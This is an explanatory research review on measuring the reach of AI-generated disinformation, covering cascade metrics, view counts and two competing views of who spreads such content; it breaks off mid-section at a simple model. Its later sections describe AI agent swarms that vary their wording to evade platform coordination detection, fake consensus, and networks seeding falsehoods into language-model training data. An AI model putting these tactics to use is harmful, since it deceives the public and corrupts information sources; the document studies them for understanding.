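# Who amplifies disinformation, and how to measure the reach of AI-generated disinformation

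## What a cascade is and what reach means

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation includes all false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Social media platforms keep records of who posted a claim and who shared it. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used those records, mostly from Twitter (now X) and Facebook, to study how false claims travel and which accounts spread them.

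Most of that work concerns content that people wrote, filmed or edited themselves. Generative models now make text, images, audio and video cheaply. State propagandists use them, as do content farms (businesses that mass-produce material for advertising money) and people who live off payments from video platforms. AI-generated content, meaning content made wholly or mainly by a model, already accounts for a sizeable share of the misinformation on some platforms. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, fact-checkers judged samples of widely viewed posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, on five subjects including health and migration. AI-generated posts made up 24% of the misinformation they identified on TikTok and 19% on YouTube.

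### Who does what

Suppose a man who runs a content farm (the producer) uses a video model to make a fake news clip in which a reporter announces that the dam above a town has cracked. He sends the clip to a few messaging groups, and a woman in one of them (the first poster) uploads it to a social network, where she has 80 followers. A local radio presenter with 30,000 followers sees her post and reshares it. The presenter is an amplifier, an account that passes content on to an audience the producer did not already have. The audience is everyone who sees the clip, most of whom scroll past without interacting with it.

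One person can fill several of these roles. A producer who posts from his own page, for example, is also the first poster. In the dam example, though, there are at least three reasonable answers to the question of who spread the clip. The network's records include the woman and the presenter but not the man, because he never posted there.

A supersharer is one of the few accounts that together post most of the misinformation in a sample. A superspreader is an account whose misinformation posts are widely reshared by other people. The first term describes volume and the second describes influence. Someone who posts two hundred false links a day to forty followers may well be a supersharer but won't become a superspreader. The radio presenter could be a superspreader with one post a month.

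### Cascades and their shape

A cascade is an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. Researchers draw it as a tree, with the original poster at the root and a line joining each resharer to the account they reshared from.

A single claim can have many cascades. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), a study of fact-checked stories on Twitter, gives the example of a rumour that ten people tweet independently and nobody retweets. That rumour has ten cascades, each of size one. A viewer who downloads the dam clip and uploads it again also starts a new cascade, and nothing in the data links it to the old one. If a producer posts one claim from a hundred accounts, each cascade can therefore look small even when the claim reaches many people in total.

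Three simple measures describe a cascade:

- Size is the number of accounts in it. Vosoughi and colleagues include the first poster. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, count only the reshares, so their sizes run one lower.
- Depth is the number of steps from the first poster to the most distant resharer.
- Breadth is the largest number of reshares at any one step.

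A post with five direct reshares and a post passed along a chain of six accounts both produce cascades of six accounts. The first cascade has depth 1 and breadth 5, while the second has depth 5 and breadth 1. People would call the first a broadcast and the second "viral", and a number that measures this difference is useful.

The usual one comes from Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree:

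$$v(T) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of accounts in the tree $T$, and $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest path between accounts $i$ and $j$. The sum counts each pair once, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the result is a plain average of the distances.

Six accounts make 15 pairs. In the star (one post, five direct reshares), the first poster is one step from each of the five resharers, which adds 5 to the total distance. The ten pairs of resharers are each two steps apart, through the first poster, which adds 20. The score is 25/15, or about 1.67. In the chain, five pairs are one step apart, four are two steps apart, three are three steps apart, two are four steps apart, and one is five steps apart. The total distance is 5 + 8 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 35, so the score is 35/15, or about 2.33.

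The gap between a star and a chain widens quickly with size. A star of $n$ accounts scores $2 - 2/n$, which rises towards 2 but stays below it however many people reshare the post. A chain scores $(n+1)/3$, which is nearly 34 for a hundred accounts.

Goel and colleagues explain how both depth and average depth can mislead, as an example with 100 accounts shows. Suppose a post passes from A to B to C to D to E, and E is a celebrity who draws 95 direct reshares. The average resharer is 4.9 steps from A, which suggests that the post spread through long chains of people, but 95 of the 99 reshares came directly from E. Structural virality is 2.1, close to that of a star. Now suppose E posts first and draws the same 95 direct reshares, plus a single chain of reshares through D, C and B to A. The depth is 4 only because of that chain, and structural virality is again 2.1.

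The cascade the celebrity started and the one in which the celebrity amplified a stranger's post have the same structural virality score because they are the same tree with a different starting point, and the formula has no term for who posted first. This is a serious gap for anyone studying amplifiers. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) shows that cascades of six accounts can take twenty different shapes when the first poster's position matters, but share only six scores. Structural virality can indicate that a large hub accounted for most of the spread, but only the tree shows whether that hub was the original poster or an amplifier. Recovering the tree is hard because X, Bluesky and several other platforms credit every reshare to the original poster, as DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues point out in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*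 (2024).

Most cascades are too small to have much shape to measure. Goel and colleagues followed about a billion of them on Twitter, all starting from links to popular news, video, image and petition sites posted between July 2011 and June 2012. The average size was 1.3 accounts, and only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100. Among those that did, size was only weakly related to structural virality, if at all. The correlation was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and roughly zero for pictures and videos. Even picture and video cascades with 10,000 reposts or more had a median structural virality below 3. So content that "went viral", in the everyday sense of becoming very popular, mostly did so because an account with a great many followers had posted it. The data come from before recommendation algorithms filled Twitter's feed, and the figures may not apply to newer platforms.

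### Reach, exposures, views and engagement

A cascade contains only the people who reshared a piece of content. An exposure is one instance of a platform showing the content to a person, and reach is the number of different people exposed at least once. Engagement is the visible reaction: likes, replies and reshares.

| Post | Reach (people) | Exposures | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather warning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
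| A clip that loops in one group's feed | 1,000 | 12,000 | 60 |
| A quarrel about a football manager | 2,000 | 2,500 | 400 |

Each post ranks first on one measure. The weather warning reached the most people but provoked the least reaction, so a researcher with only engagement data would rank it last.

When a producer posts many versions of one claim, exposures add up across posts but reach does not. If the same 1,000 people see two versions once each, the claim has had 2,000 exposures but has reached 1,000 people.

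Published work often blurs these terms. Vosoughi and colleagues write that falsehood "reached" more people than the truth, but they counted only people who retweeted and had no data on who merely saw a tweet. González-Bailón and colleagues, who worked with Meta and its internal records, distinguish the terms more clearly. They treat someone who sees a post without resharing it as part of the post's reach but not part of its tree, and they warn that a post many people see but few reshare will wrongly look irrelevant in reshare data. However, they then report the number of views, which is closer to exposures than to people.

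Platforms usually publish views, which can count the same person more than once. According to X's *About view counts*, a person who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. X tells users on the same page that this figure shows a post's "reach". On Facebook, a person who sees a photo three times in a day adds three views, according to Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024), while the older "impressions" metric would have recorded one.

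Meta estimates how many accounts see posts on Facebook. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) calls these accounts "content viewers", counts them separately from content views, and ranks the top posts by viewers. The top post in the United States between April and June 2026 had 38.9 million viewers. This is about as close to reach as public data comes, but it covers only Facebook's main feed, and one person may have two accounts. In *Introducing Graph API v25.0 and Marketing API v25.0*, Jain (2026) announced that Meta planned to retire the "reach" metric it offers outside developers in June 2026 in favour of "viewers", the number of people who saw a piece of content.

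Platforms also change how they count a metric without changing its name. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short (a short vertical video) each time it starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live* reports the same change for longer videos and live streams from 24 August 2026. A chart of views on AI-generated Shorts that runs across March 2025 could show a jump caused entirely by the new counting rule.

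Prevalence is the share of content, or of views, that is misinformation or AI-generated. Measuring by content gives very different results from measuring by views, because most posts have almost no audience. Science Feedback weighted its samples by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected for fact-checking as one with 10,000. About 25% of the TikTok sample was misinformation. Of that misinformation, 24% was AI-generated, so AI-generated misinformation made up roughly 6% of what TikTok users saw on the five subjects. The 25% and 6% figures don't apply to TikTok as a whole, because the samples came from keyword searches on subjects where misinformation is common.

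All of these measures apply to posts. To rate a whole influence operation, a coordinated campaign that may run hundreds of accounts, analysts sometimes use the Breakout Scale. Its six categories are based on how far the operation has spread across platforms, communities and media.

### Why most studies measure misinformation

Whether a post is disinformation depends on the intent behind it, which is seldom clear from the post itself. In the dam example, the radio presenter believed the clip and the man who made it did not, but the clip was the same. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback concluded that nobody can formally identify intent from isolated posts, so it uses the term "mis/disinformation". Vosoughi and colleagues likewise make no claim about the intent of the people who spread the stories in their data. Evidence of intent generally has to come from outside the post, such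 as leaked instructions or payments that link a set of accounts to one operator. Researchers can rarely get such evidence for thousands of posts at once, so they measure misinformation even when they are worried about disinformation.

AI-generated content is not necessarily disinformation. A generated video may be satire, an advertisement, or the work of someone who sincerely believes what it depicts. Motives for spreading disinformation also vary. The European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation counts falsehoods spread for economic gain as well as those meant to deceive the public. A content farmer, for example, may not care whether viewers believe a video's claims as long as they watch to the end.

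The existing studies describe misinformation made mostly by people, and they describe its spread mainly through reshares. A small minority of accounts did most of the sharing, and misinformation usually reached a large audience through someone who already had one. A producer with a generative model can publish a thousand versions of a claim and let a recommendation system find viewers for a few of them, with no amplifier involved. Or, like nearly everything else on these platforms, all the versions may go unseen until a presenter with 30,000 followers shares one. Can the patterns found for human-made content guide the measurement of AI-generated content, or does measuring its reach require different assumptions about who spreads it?

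## The view that amplifiers limit reach, so the old patterns hold

Some researchers expect AI-generated misinformation to spread much as older misinformation did. They accept that models make false content cheaper and more convincing, but argue that production costs never did much to limit its reach. In their view, producers lack an audience, and a generative model doesn't give them one.

### The argument from scarce attention

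Simon, Altay and Mercier made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the year after ChatGPT's release. They reason that more supply leads people to consume more misinformation only if supply was short before, or if people wanted misinformation they couldn't find. They think neither is true, because misinformation is rarely behind a paywall and is already so plentiful that most of it goes unnoticed. People who want it are also easy to satisfy, because the details of a story matter less to them than the narrative it supports. Someone looking for proof that vaccines kill can already find plenty of stories, and an AI-generated one mostly competes with those.

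A false claim has no effect until somebody sees it, and people don't have more time to look at posts when more are published. A new clip can therefore get views only by taking them from something else, such as football, recipes or the few news outlets that most people rely on.

Simon, Altay and Mercier call the cost of reaching people the bottleneck. A model makes it cheaper to write a message for a particular kind of voter, but putting that message in front of the voter costs the same as before.

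They also doubt that better fakes would change much, because producers of misinformation have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother with it. Since reliable content is so much more common than misinformation, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content before it added more reading of misinformation than of reliable content. If misinformation is 1% of what people read, a 1% rise in reading of reliable content adds as much as a 99% rise in reading of misinformation. If misinformation is 5%, it adds as much as a 19% rise.

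In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay returned to the question after the 2024 elections. They split the fear of a flood of AI misinformation into three premises: that AI helps misinformation more than it helps reliable information, that the resulting content reaches people and holds their attention, and that it then persuades them. They grant the first for the sake of argument and call the second "the main bottleneck".

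They also put more weight on who posts a piece of content. They write that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality one shared by an average user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. A producer can hardly use AI to gain that kind of trust, even if it improves the video, so an amplifier can supply credibility as well as an audience.

### Who sees misinformation

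The claim that most people see little misinformation rests on measurements from before generative AI became common. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed these measurements in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024). Their main complaint about public debate is that people quote large numbers without a denominator. For example, Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds.

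The shares are also small on other measures, although their size depends on what is counted in the total. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. When researchers counted television as well as online content, fake news sites accounted for 0.1% of Americans' media diet.

A small minority of people accounted for most of this exposure. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites during and just after the 2016 campaign. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels between July and December 2020.

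Budak and colleagues argue that these people mostly sought out the material. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and 41% of views of far-right videos came through links from other sites. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are very rare.

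When misinformation does reach a wide public, Budak and colleagues attribute much of that reach to politicians and journalists, who often pass viral falsehoods to far more people than encounter them directly online.

Most of the researchers identified misinformation by its source, using lists of untrustworthy websites, and had little data on what people saw inside mobile apps. A fake news clip that a new account uploads to TikTok comes from no listed website, and people watch it in an app. Low exposure to untrustworthy websites in 2016 is therefore only indirect evidence about exposure to AI-generated video now.

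### Can a low average hide heavy exposure?

Suppose that 10,000 people are exposed to misinformation 50,000 times in total, and that 1% of them receive 80% of the exposures, as on Twitter in 2016. The overall average is five exposures per person, but those 100 people average 400 each and the other 9,900 average about one. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would be reassured when they should be worried about the 100.

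Budak and colleagues agree with this objection. They recommend that platforms and researchers measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of harm is greatest, and they cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. Berger (2024) noted that they set out to refute three very specific claims: that average exposure is high, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation.

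Reach can also be low when a small group is heavily exposed. In the example, 40,000 of the 50,000 exposures add only 100 people to the total reached. If AI-generated content goes mainly to the same 100 people, exposures will rise but reach will barely change.

This reply works when the small group is made up of people who seek out misinformation, but less well when it is a town or a language community. All 5,000 people living below the dam could see the cracked-dam clip in one evening without looking for it, and this would not show up in a national average. A researcher would have to measure exposure in the town itself.

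### The 78 election deepfakes

The best-known test of this view against real AI-generated content is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published in December 2024. They examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide, and classified each by whether its maker intended to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

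Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. These included a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice, and Venezuelan journalists who used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. All 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the 2024 US election and found "cheap fakes", such as real footage with a false caption or a misleading cut, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

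In one of their examples, the amplifier was Donald Trump, who shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. One picture showed a post full of AI-generated fans, which was labeled "satire". Two others were real photographs of a Trump supporter who also liked Swift. The pictures made headlines because a presidential candidate had shared them. He could have achieved much the same effect by handing out free T-shirts at a rally.

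The study supports less than its title suggests. *WIRED*'s journalists recorded cases they noticed, so the 78 are not a random sample of AI-generated election content, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing. A German Marshall Fund list had 133, though it started in September 2023. The cost estimate is also for a single item. A few hundred dollars is little for one fake video, but a thousand versions at $300 each would cost $300,000, and AI lets a content farm produce many versions cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure how many people saw any of the 78.

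Simon and Altay collected other counts from 2024, and these were low too:

- In India, researchers gathered 2 million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 that went viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content, or about 1%.
- Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections.
- For the British general election, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes. It concluded that human influencers and older methods of interference did more than AI to make disinformation go viral.

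Caution, as well as scarce attention, may explain these low numbers. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes the rarity of deceptive deepfakes partly to caution among influencers and political consultants. They made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. The paper presents this as an alternative to explanations based on quality, cost and distribution. If the paper is right, the 2024 counts may be a poor guide to anonymous producers, who have no reputation to lose.

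### What has changed since 2024

AI-generated content is no longer a negligible part of fact-checkers' work. In June 2026, 32 fact-checking organisations in the European Union and Norway published 1,361 articles, and 210 of them (15%) dealt with content made or altered with AI, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). In February, EDMO had counted 211 out of 1,253 (17%). In Britain, AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

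These figures come from different organisations than the 2024 ones, and fact-checkers choose what to check, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The figures also don't measure audiences. Science Feedback's figure for TikTok, 24% of misinformation, is more useful because it is weighted by views.

Even so, a growing AI share of misinformation doesn't refute the view. Imagine a platform where misinformation gets 100 million views a month, and AI's share of those views rises from 1% to 24%. If the total is still 100 million, AI-generated posts have replaced older kinds of misinformation, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. If the total has grown to 130 million, the extra supply may have drawn a larger audience. Fact-checkers' article counts can't distinguish these cases because they don't include total views.

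A raw count of views can't measure reach on its own either. O'Leary reports that Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation and disinformation that people had seen tens of millions of times. Budak and colleagues would compare that count with total views. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the United States had 776.3 million views but accounted for only 0.04% of all content views there.

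Political advertising has changed the most. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Not every such ad is deceptive. The spending fits the claim that reaching people is the expensive part, but it also shows that a producer with money can buy an audience without relying on an amplifier. The same was true of the fake message in Joe Biden's voice that automated phone calls delivered to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, telling them to stay at home. Its maker said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

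Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of an AI catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". Whether the view that amplifiers limit reach still holds depends more on whether its premises are still true than on what happened in 2024.

### The premises

The view depends on four premises, and each could fail in some places while holding in others.

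- People can already find all the misinformation they want. Simon and Altay allow an exception for "data voids", subjects on which little information circulates. A small town's mayoral race might be one.
- People see misinformation mainly because they seek it out or follow someone who posts it. The evidence comes largely from websites, Twitter and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. It may not apply to a feed in which an algorithm picks short videos from strangers.
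- AI makes content cheaper but leaves the cost of distribution alone. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots could befriend people on social media in large numbers and then feed them misinformation.
- Most people rely on sources that have good reason not to mislead them. Simon and Altay argue that a news outlet caught using AI to deceive its audience would be finished. Politicians evidently run less of a risk.

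The last premise is also the most specific to certain countries, since both papers by Simon and Altay draw mainly on wealthy democracies with competitive media. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more misinformation, partly because platforms do less about it there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to countries other than the United States.

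### What to expect if the view is right

If amplifiers limit reach, sharing and exposure should stay concentrated. The few accounts identified in studies of supersharers would have AI-generated material to share as well, and a small group of willing consumers would account for most exposures. The great majority of producers' posts would get almost no views. AI companies' reports of influence operations that drew little engagement fit this expectation.

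These authors' account of demand implies a forecast about how disinformation spreads across borders, though none of them makes it. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that conspiracy theories are about equally available everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. If local grievances and loyalties determine what people want, cheap translation won't spread a claim far. A foreign producer's post should stay obscure until a domestic politician, journalist or influencer picks it up.

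An AI-generated post should also spread no further than a human-made post that makes the same claim to the same followers. With total attention fixed, the average post should get fewer views as the number of posts grows. If 1,000 false posts get a million views in total, they average 1,000 each. If 9,000 AI-generated posts are added and the total stays the same, the average drops to 100.

However, producers' shares of the views can change even if the total stays fixed. If the million views were spread evenly across all 10,000 posts, the AI producers would get 900,000 of them, even though no post did well and the public saw no more misinformation than before. Simon and Altay would have to answer that views aren't spread evenly, because people choose what to watch by who posted it. To test whether this is true of feeds, a researcher would need to record views for each producer as well as for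 each post.

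## The view that AI changes who spreads, so the old patterns fail

Other researchers think AI is making disinformation producers less dependent on amplifiers who already have an audience. One operator can now run many convincing accounts that endorse each other's posts, so a producer can supply its own amplifiers. Recommendation feeds also show posts to people who have never followed the account that posted them, so a producer may not need amplifiers at all.

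### One operator with many accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make the first argument in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*. They start from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll operation of 2016. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency depended on human labour. At its height, a team of 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week, about two and a half each, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can remove the limits that human labour put on cost, pace and the number of new attempts.

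They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adapt in real time to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

Older bot networks mostly repeated the same messages. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* uses the term "CopyPasta" for campaigns in which many accounts repeatedly post one hand-written message. Platforms can catch such networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. AI agents that each write in their own style and post at their own hours are harder to catch that way, and they can adjust what they say to each community they join.

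If one operator used AI to run many accounts, studies that count accounts would become less reliable. Suppose the operator publishes 20,000 posts a day through 1,000 accounts, 20 posts from each. No single account would stand out as a supersharer. The old pattern, in which a few accounts do most of the sharing, would become weaker in the data even though one operator produced all 20,000 posts.

*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reported that leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company aligned with the government, describe synthetic personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *The New York Times*, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had gone further. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of AI agents opened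 networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with very little human involvement. The campaigns were "crude", but they show that software can now do most of the work of running an operation. This does not mean that the operation will find an audience.

### Manufactured agreement

Fake accounts can also change how real people judge a claim. In the case of the cracked dam clip, a resident sees the news from a man who fishes below the dam, then a parent at the local school, then a retired engineer. If these are three strangers, each post is a reason to take the claim more seriously.

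Suppose three posts report a crack, and each writer is twice as likely to report one if it exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by eight, so a resident who started at 1 to 20 (about 5%) ends at 8 to 20 (about 29%). But the resident can't tell whether one operator wrote all three. If so, the posts count as one report at most, and the odds should no more than double, to 2 to 20 (about 9%).

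Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus. They argue that what peers seem to think influences people's opinions more than evidence does, and that people may then share the claim themselves. In that case the fake accounts recruit human amplifiers as well as replace them. The radio presenter with 30,000 followers might reshare the clip because forty locals seem worried about it, and researchers studying the cascade would then attribute the spread to the presenter.

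Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated messaging and put engagement ahead of authenticity. They also describe an outcome that would support the opposing view. If AI-written posts flood the feeds, ranking algorithms and users may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities and politicians, and amplifiers would matter more than they do now.

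### A simulated network

Researchers can't ethically release thousands of fake accounts on a real platform, so some use simulations instead. In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) built a model called SimSoM on a real follower network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. At each step, an account either posts something new or reshares a message from its feed. It is more likely to reshare messages that are appealing, recent, or popular with the accounts it follows.

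Every message has a quality score and a separate appeal score. The researchers added fake accounts, whose messages always have zero quality, and measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds. They varied the chance that a real user follows a given fake account, how much exposure the fake accounts' messages get, and how appealing those messages are.

| What the fake accounts achieve | Average quality of real users' feeds, compared with no fake accounts |
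|---|---|
| Each real user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Under 50% |
| Their messages get 32 times the exposure of authentic ones (1% chance of following) | Under 70% |
| All their messages have maximum appeal (1% chance of following) | About 70% |
| 10% chance of following and 32 times the exposure | 40% |
| 10% chance of following, 32 times the exposure and maximum appeal | 30% |

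Quality was bound to fall because the fake accounts post only worthless messages, so the differences between rows are more informative. Gaining followers did more damage than posting in bulk or making posts more appealing, and fake accounts with no real followers were harmless. This partly supports the view that the scarce resource is an audience. But a 10% chance of following is a strong assumption, because it gives each fake account about 1,000 real followers in a network of 10,000.

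However, the fake accounts did more harm when their followers were spread evenly across the network than when the accounts concentrated on influential users. If that holds outside the model, a producer could reach a large public through many small audiences, and a researcher who looked only for superspreaders would miss it.

The model also records who sees a message without resharing it, which few studies of real platforms can do. Exposure was about ten times the number of reshares. For cascades of 10 to 1,000 reshares, exposure grew roughly as the number of reshares to the power 0.8 for messages from fake accounts and 0.56 for messages from authentic ones. A tenfold increase in reshares therefore went with about 6.3 times the exposure for fake accounts and 3.6 times for authentic ones. Converting reshares into views at one fixed rate would give wrong estimates for both.

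SimSoM's users see only what the accounts they follow post or reshare, so researchers can't use the model to test what happens when a platform recommends posts from strangers.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Evidence from a real operation is rarer. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025; not the paper of the same name on cautious influencers) studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet and used fictitious journalists. Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From about 20 September it used a language model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

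The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles. The notes helped the researchers date the switch and revealed parts of the instructions, including one to take a cynical tone about the US government. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It had slowed down in the two months before, so the researchers used its earlier, busier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

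They also report that the range of topics widened. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and they calculated the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

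This is an odd measure of a website's range, because it averages scores for single articles. A site that ran 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero. The rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. The site had previously relied on a few highly partisan outlets, but it could now take a mainstream story and add its own slant.

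To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of quality. According to one leaked note, they used GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's.

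All of these results concern production. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. It was one of more than a dozen stories the operation had carefully invented, and the researchers think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine. AI helped create that appearance, but the yacht story still spread through people with their own audiences.

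### Feeds that find the audience

In a feed that shows only accounts people follow, the woman with 80 followers can reach at most 80 people with the dam clip unless somebody reshares it. A recommendation feed can show it to people who have never heard of her, and if they keep watching, it can show the clip to many more. The ranking system amplifies the clip, and no account appears in the data as having passed it on.

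People who make money from video have an obvious reason to mass-produce it for such feeds. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) reported for Semafor on a business built on "ghost creators", who use paid actors and AI writing to reach millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalised videos attacking Democrats. Different actors can deliver the same script, whereas a swarm puts one message into many different words.

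Videos with human actors are a borderline case of AI-generated content, and a sensationalised video isn't necessarily false. A total in the millions could also come from two or three hits or from thousands of videos with modest audiences. Only the second would suggest that a producer doesn't need hits.

Chatbots can also spread disinformation without a human amplifier. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video's view count doesn't include people who got its false claims only from a chatbot.

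Some operations may target language models. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects training data for language models. If so, the network's visitor numbers would be a poor measure of how many people eventually encounter its claims.

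### Effort and effect

Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, accepts part of this case. She writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. In one example, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used the AI model Claude to churn out articles. But she considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

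A month earlier, DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, warned against mistaking effort for impact. X had just reported a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected was Chinese. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the case. DiResta recalled six networks from China and Iran that had targeted the 2022 US midterms on Twitter. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

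A tweet without likes may still have had viewers. Those networks also predate the tools that worry Schroeder and colleagues. But better tools don't guarantee a larger audience. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, operators linked to Russia used ChatGPT to set up a convincing fake research institute, with its own papers and the names of real experts, but few people saw its posts.

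Experiments on persuasion leave the same gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside studies. One likely reason is that study participants have already agreed to have the conversation, while an operator has to get strangers to start one.

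An operation can also succeed without changing anyone's mind. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who worked on the DC Weekly study, have since studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Zelenskyy. They tracked the stories across social media and measured how much the stories showed up in people's Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce that research in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* by saying that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Doubts about persuasion therefore don't settle whether AI extends reach, which matters whether an operation aims to persuade people or to change what they talk about.

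### The disagreement in one model

A simple model shows where the two views part. Call it a pick-up when an amplifier or a recommendation feed gives an item a large audience. Then:

$$\text{total views} = (\text{items} \times \text{baseline views}) + (\text{items picked up} \times \text{views per pick-up})$$

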